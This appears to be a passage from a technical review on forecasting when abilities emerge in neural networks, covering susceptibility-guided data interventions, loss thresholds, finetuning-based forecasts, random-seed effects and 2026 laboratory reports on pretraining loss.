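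The measurements suggested that adding more "almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing parentheses, would raise the LLC of the nesting algorithm. They also suggested that adding "almost equal" sequences would raise the LLC of the counting algorithm. These sequences have two extra parentheses of one kind and tend to have more closing than opening parentheses for much of their length.

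For each type, Wang and Murfet built a training set enriched with that type, measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on it, and then trained 100 new networks on it. In the last column, 1 means that a network always follows the nesting rule and 0 means that it always follows the counting rule.

| Training data | Predicted effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
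|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Rises for counting | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as predicted at both steps, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second moved the outcome in the intended direction, but it made nesting simpler when it was expected to make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the linear relation to hold. About 500 in 100,000 randomly generated sequences are "almost nested", but the enriched training set contained 36,600 added copies of such sequences among 200,000 examples.

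The theory also can't predict how many networks will learn each algorithm, only which way the proportions should shift. With 200,000 examples, an LLC difference of 1 should make the simpler algorithm about 200,000 times as probable, ignoring lower-order terms. An ideal Bayesian learner would therefore nearly always choose the same algorithm unless the two LLCs were almost equal, but SGD produced a mixture on the original data.

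### When the data matters

Susceptibilities computed from a finished network give each example a single effect, regardless of when the network saw it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* introduced stagewise data attribution, which tracks these effects from checkpoint to checkpoint. It uses the influence, the susceptibility of the loss on one example to the weight given to another. If the influence is negative, giving more weight to the second example helps the network learn the first.

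The theory predicts how influence should behave around a Bayesian transition. If the posterior gives probability p to the old solution and 1 − p to the new one, the covariance between the losses on examples i and j gains the term

p(1 − p) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

where Δ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on an example. This term is largest when p is one half, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition, especially for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign.

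Both effects appeared in a linear network that learned the properties of eight living things. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt while it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The researchers then removed "dog" from the training data for 100 epochs at different times. For "cat", the removal did the most harm around epoch 3,000, when the measured influence was lowest, and the most good around epoch 6,000, when it was highest.

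They ran a similar test on induction in a 3-million-parameter transformer. For 500 steps in each run, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair. All runs had the same starting weights and data order. Without the intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Interventions starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 brought this forward, to as early as step 5,000. One starting at step 2,000 had little effect on the timing, and earlier interventions delayed the heads or prevented stable heads from forming.

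This pattern matched the influence between induction tokens in the unmodified run, which declined slowly for about 2,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who saw the faster decline at step 4,000, about 3,000 steps before the heads would normally form, would have reason to expect extra repetition to speed up their formation. However, the evidence is thin because the experiment used one run per window and had no rule fixed in advance for reading the curve. The researchers also chose the tokens with a simple definition of a repeated pair, so speeding up this circuit doesn't require susceptibilities for every token.

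Wang and Murfet applied their weights from the first step, when the short interventions were harmful, and induction heads still formed earlier. If early repetition was also harmful in their networks, the later benefit must have outweighed the harm.

### Later tests

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. This one favored long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers wanted it to do worse on an "easy" set of comparisons, in which the longer or more formatted answer is the better one, and to do better on a "hard" set, in which the longer or more formatted answer is the worse one.

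Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard set and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy set. The target also included a lower loss on a "normal" set with matching styles, but accuracy there fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%.

The largest side effect was a 44-percentage-point drop in accuracy on easy comparisons for questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was ranked below a much longer answer. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight reduced the drop to 13 points, and setting separate targets for each subject area reduced it to 1.7 points. As in the two-by-two example, the equation can only protect properties that someone has included in it.

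Without new measurements, the same weights also raised accuracy on the hard set in other models, by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family but by only 2.8 points in a model of a different family.

In a November study, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 16-by-16 grids. The grids varied in their share of occupied cells, but those cells always formed a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities for the cells that had to be occupied to complete a path suggested that the network would learn the path rule faster from sparser grids. When the researchers retrained the network, sparser grids did speed up learning, and denser grids slowed it.

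Hitchcock and colleagues also studied a network that simulates colliding grains. One of its susceptibilities changed sign just as the network began to handle collisions, so the sign change could help detect this ability but did not forecast it.

### Direction, size and date

The researchers made their predictions before retraining, and most of these interventions moved the outcome in the predicted direction. This is stronger evidence than an association found in a finished run. It also partly addresses the concern that Bayesian theory may not apply to SGD, since quantities defined for the posterior correctly predicted how ordinary training would respond.

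The researchers did not predict the size of the shifts. The response equation predicts size only for small changes to the data, and they made large ones to get a visible effect. In the reward model, the requested changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore relied on the equation only for the direction of the intervention and chose its strength by trying several values. A stricter test would change the data by a few percent, compare the measured response with the prediction, and increase the change until the two disagreed.

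Smaller changes would not be enough to predict a date, because the equation contains no training time. It describes how an average near one checkpoint would respond to different data, not how many steps SGD would need to reach a new solution. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, notes that susceptibilities are averages over a posterior, whereas a network's real response appears only when training continues. He briefly tripled the weight decay at many checkpoints of networks learning modular addition, and repeated each test with different random batches. The responses after 500 steps were highly reproducible, so a theory could try to predict how a checkpoint responds to an intervention.

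The forecasts also depend on earlier runs. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in networks that had already learned the induction circuit or one of the two parenthesis algorithms. Measuring them at an early checkpoint may not work, because Gordon and colleagues expect a network's response to a pattern to be near zero until it has developed structure for that pattern. The grid experiment is a partial exception because its susceptibilities favored sparse grids at every checkpoint measured, so an early checkpoint would have led to the same recommendation.

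Measuring susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the network once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models and suggest training a second network to estimate the susceptibilities.

Changing the data may help forecasting most immediately by producing the blocked runs researchers need to count false alarms. If researchers can use susceptibilities measured in one trained network to identify the data an ability depends on, they could remove that data, retrain, and check whether a proposed precursor still appears without the ability.

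## Comparison across model sizes: forecasting abilities from smaller models

Developers can rarely retrain a frontier model with altered data, but they have smaller models and earlier checkpoints. Several methods use these to predict what a larger model will be able to do. Most predict a test score and the model size at which the score should start to rise. With one more step, they can also predict when an ability will appear during training.

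### From a loss curve to a date

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For a fixed model size, a typical form is

L(D) = L∞ + (D₀/D)^α

Here D is the number of training tokens, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and D₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability appears whenever the loss reaches a certain value η, solving for D gives its date:

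D = D₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.4 after 100 billion tokens and would eventually level off at 1.8, with α equal to 0.3. Its loss would reach 2.2 after about 390 billion tokens. The forecast for an ability depends heavily on the loss at which it appears. An ability that appears at 2.3 would arrive after 180 billion tokens, and one that appears at 2.1 after a trillion.

Scaling laws also usually describe finished runs. Developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, so a model partway through a long run has a somewhat higher loss than a model whose shorter run ended at that point. To forecast when an ability will appear during a run, developers need a loss curve for the schedule they plan to use.

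### Abilities that appear at a fixed loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for such thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a checkpoint on 12 benchmarks. Checkpoints with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of model size. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion weights, largely fell on the same curves of score against loss.

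Scores improved steadily from the start on eight benchmarks, but stayed at the level of guessing on the other four until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to guessing on them.

Nobody has explained why such different tests share a threshold, but Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are simply harder. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole reason, because GSM8K asks for open answers and another multiple-choice exam improved steadily.

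Developers can use the loss threshold from one model to predict when another will gain the same ability. If a small model trained on a lot of data starts to solve word problems at a loss of 2.2, they can expect a larger model to do so at the same loss, and its loss curve shows when. But someone has to train the first model past the threshold. Du and colleagues stress that extrapolating from models with higher losses doesn't reveal such abilities in advance. The 2.2 threshold also applies only to their tokenizer and mixture of text, since both affect the loss.

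### Whether the jump comes from the metric

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models perform at chance and larger ones suddenly do better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the argument, accuracy jumps while the probability of each correct token changes smoothly with scale.

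Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 1% to 12% to 82%. Small models would get almost no answers right, but a forecaster who measured their token probabilities would see steady progress and could extrapolate it.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea by sampling many answers to each problem to measure very low success rates. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost always fail. With enough attempts, researchers can measure its success rate and see whether a slightly larger model does better.

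According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), developers typically use the training budget to predict the probability of the correct answer, a finer metric than accuracy, and then predict accuracy from that probability. The paper proposes predicting accuracy directly from the budget, and finds that the relationship is predictable on several popular benchmarks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods for models that act as agents. Some predict scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability. A forecast based on release dates estimates how well models released in a given month will perform, so it can't predict when an ability will appear during a training run.

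However, finer metrics don't remove every jump. Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct choice on MMLU and C-Eval, and it too stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which measures the error in all the predicted probabilities, improved earlier, but until that threshold it was no better than the score for giving all four options equal probability.

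Even with a perfectly smooth metric, researchers can compute the probability of a correct answer only after someone has named the ability and written test problems with known answers. An ability nobody has thought of has no such test, and its contribution to the overall loss is mixed with that of everything else the model is learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the metric partly explains many reported jumps, but that some reflect real transitions. It lists forecasting a threshold from small-scale measurements and internal variables as an open problem.

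### Finetuning a weaker model

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the case in which every available model still performs at chance. They finetuned such models by training them further on examples of a single task. The finetuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in their prompt. With more finetuning data, still weaker models began to succeed.

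The researchers describe the score as flat until the loss falls to a point E and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the loss before finetuning, A is the slope, and B is the score from guessing. They then describe how E depends on the number of finetuning examples m:

E(m) = k · (log m)^p + C

They fit A, B, k, p and C to the finetuned models. To make a forecast for a model that hasn't been finetuned, they set m to the small number of examples in a prompt, which extrapolates the curve to almost no finetuning.

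To test this, they fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability emerged. They then withheld more of the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast still worked:

| Benchmark | Task | Compute at emergence, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
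|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

For a single model, compute is proportional to training steps. If the method worked equally well within one run, it could forecast the event on MMLU about 23% of the way there, and on CommonsenseQA about 53%. Howe's precursor alarm comes at 84%. But 0.1 nats is a generous margin, since an error of that size moved the date by a factor of two or more in the invented example above. The method was also less consistent on GSM8K, where one forecast failed even though a forecast from weaker models had succeeded.

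Unlike the fitted laws and the precursor alarms, this method doesn't need a network that already has the ability. Snell and colleagues used it to forecast performance on APPS, a programming benchmark on which the three LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not test the prediction.

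Once an ability has emerged, forecasts can span much larger increases in compute. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI, which predicted such abilities using models trained with a thousandth of the larger model's compute. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in forecasting the first improvement over chance.

The researchers don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability it already has, so the forecast doesn't identify a structure. The forecast also requires training examples of the task. The researchers warn that finetuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

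### When the seed decides

All these forecasts treat an ability as a function of size or loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this assumption by training many networks that differed only in their random seed. In one experiment, 200 small transformers of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that mostly succeeded and one of networks that mostly failed.

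The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly once successes outnumbered failures. A study that trains one network per size, as most scaling studies do, would probably also show a sudden jump, and the size at which it appears could change with the random seed. Networks did need a minimum number of layers. One-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers at any width tested, and successful networks first appeared at three layers.

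Training many large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained model with 500 million weights, randomized its final attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all the networks scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some still scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would get. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. A model three times as large did consistently well with 10% MMLU questions.

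The two clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on MMLU answers instead of accuracy. This seriously weakens the claim that a continuous metric makes abilities predictable. The ordinary training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 networks, so it did not reveal the split. Du and colleagues' threshold could still hold well for large models, where nearly every seed succeeds, but near the minimum size, models with the same loss can either succeed or fail.

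The seed can also determine which rule a network learns. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most six-layer networks followed the correct rule on new sentences, but some consistently followed the simpler one. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, following neither rule reliably. In this case, the larger networks were more consistent, but their size didn't determine which rule they learned.

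The right forecast in such cases is a probability. If models of a certain size acquire an ability with 30% of random seeds, the best forecast for a new run, without measurements from that run, is a 30% chance. Estimating that figure with a standard error of about 5 percentage points takes around 80 runs. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the chance of success and how well a successful network will perform.

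### The attention patterns behind an ability

Seeds also affect when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten seeds of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It dated an ability to the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller networks never succeeded, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and at 410 million weights. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

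This may not conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads emerge, because the two studies measured different events. Aoyama and colleagues dated the first rise in attention to the right token, while Baherwani and colleagues dated a correct answer to one particular prompt, which may require stronger heads. The models in which some seeds failed were also small, and most of Aoyama and colleagues' models had at least 50 million weights.

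Baherwani and colleagues are unusual in connecting differences between model sizes to an internal structure. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, without changing any weights. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier network mainly lacked the right attention patterns. For the repetition task, these included a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern.

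Finding those heads required the later checkpoint, so the experiment explains a transition after the fact. The researchers also trained transformers on artificial tasks to find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn. In one task, each output bit depended on a fixed subset of the input bits. The networks could always learn patterns involving very few or nearly all of the bits, but patterns in between became harder as the input grew, and the networks could not learn them at 32 bits. When the researchers biased attention toward the right bits, training succeeded almost at once on 16-bit inputs. These results could help rank abilities by difficulty if someone knew which attention patterns each ability required, but they don't show when in training an ability would appear.

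### What laboratories reported in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the loss as a shared measure of progress that developers should use to inform common safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, but OpenAI computed them on its own code, so they aren't comparable with the threshold of 2.2.

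According to overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast is based on a loss threshold and doesn't name the capabilities. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

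Turning such a threshold into a calendar date is also difficult. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. OpenAI's own broad forecasts, in *AI progress and recommendations*, were too cautious. They predicted "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but the groundbreaking mathematics came in 2026.

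The loss also misses what models learn after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, programming and other skills. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes for Anthropic that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives these figures:

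| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3.

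Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in 19 reasoning models with public weights. At a fixed loss, their scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points per year, about half the rate for the best such models. Better training after pretraining can produce the same ability from a weaker base model, so this year's models may gain an ability before they reach the loss threshold observed in last year's. To forecast abilities that appear during reinforcement learning, developers would need a separate law for that phase.
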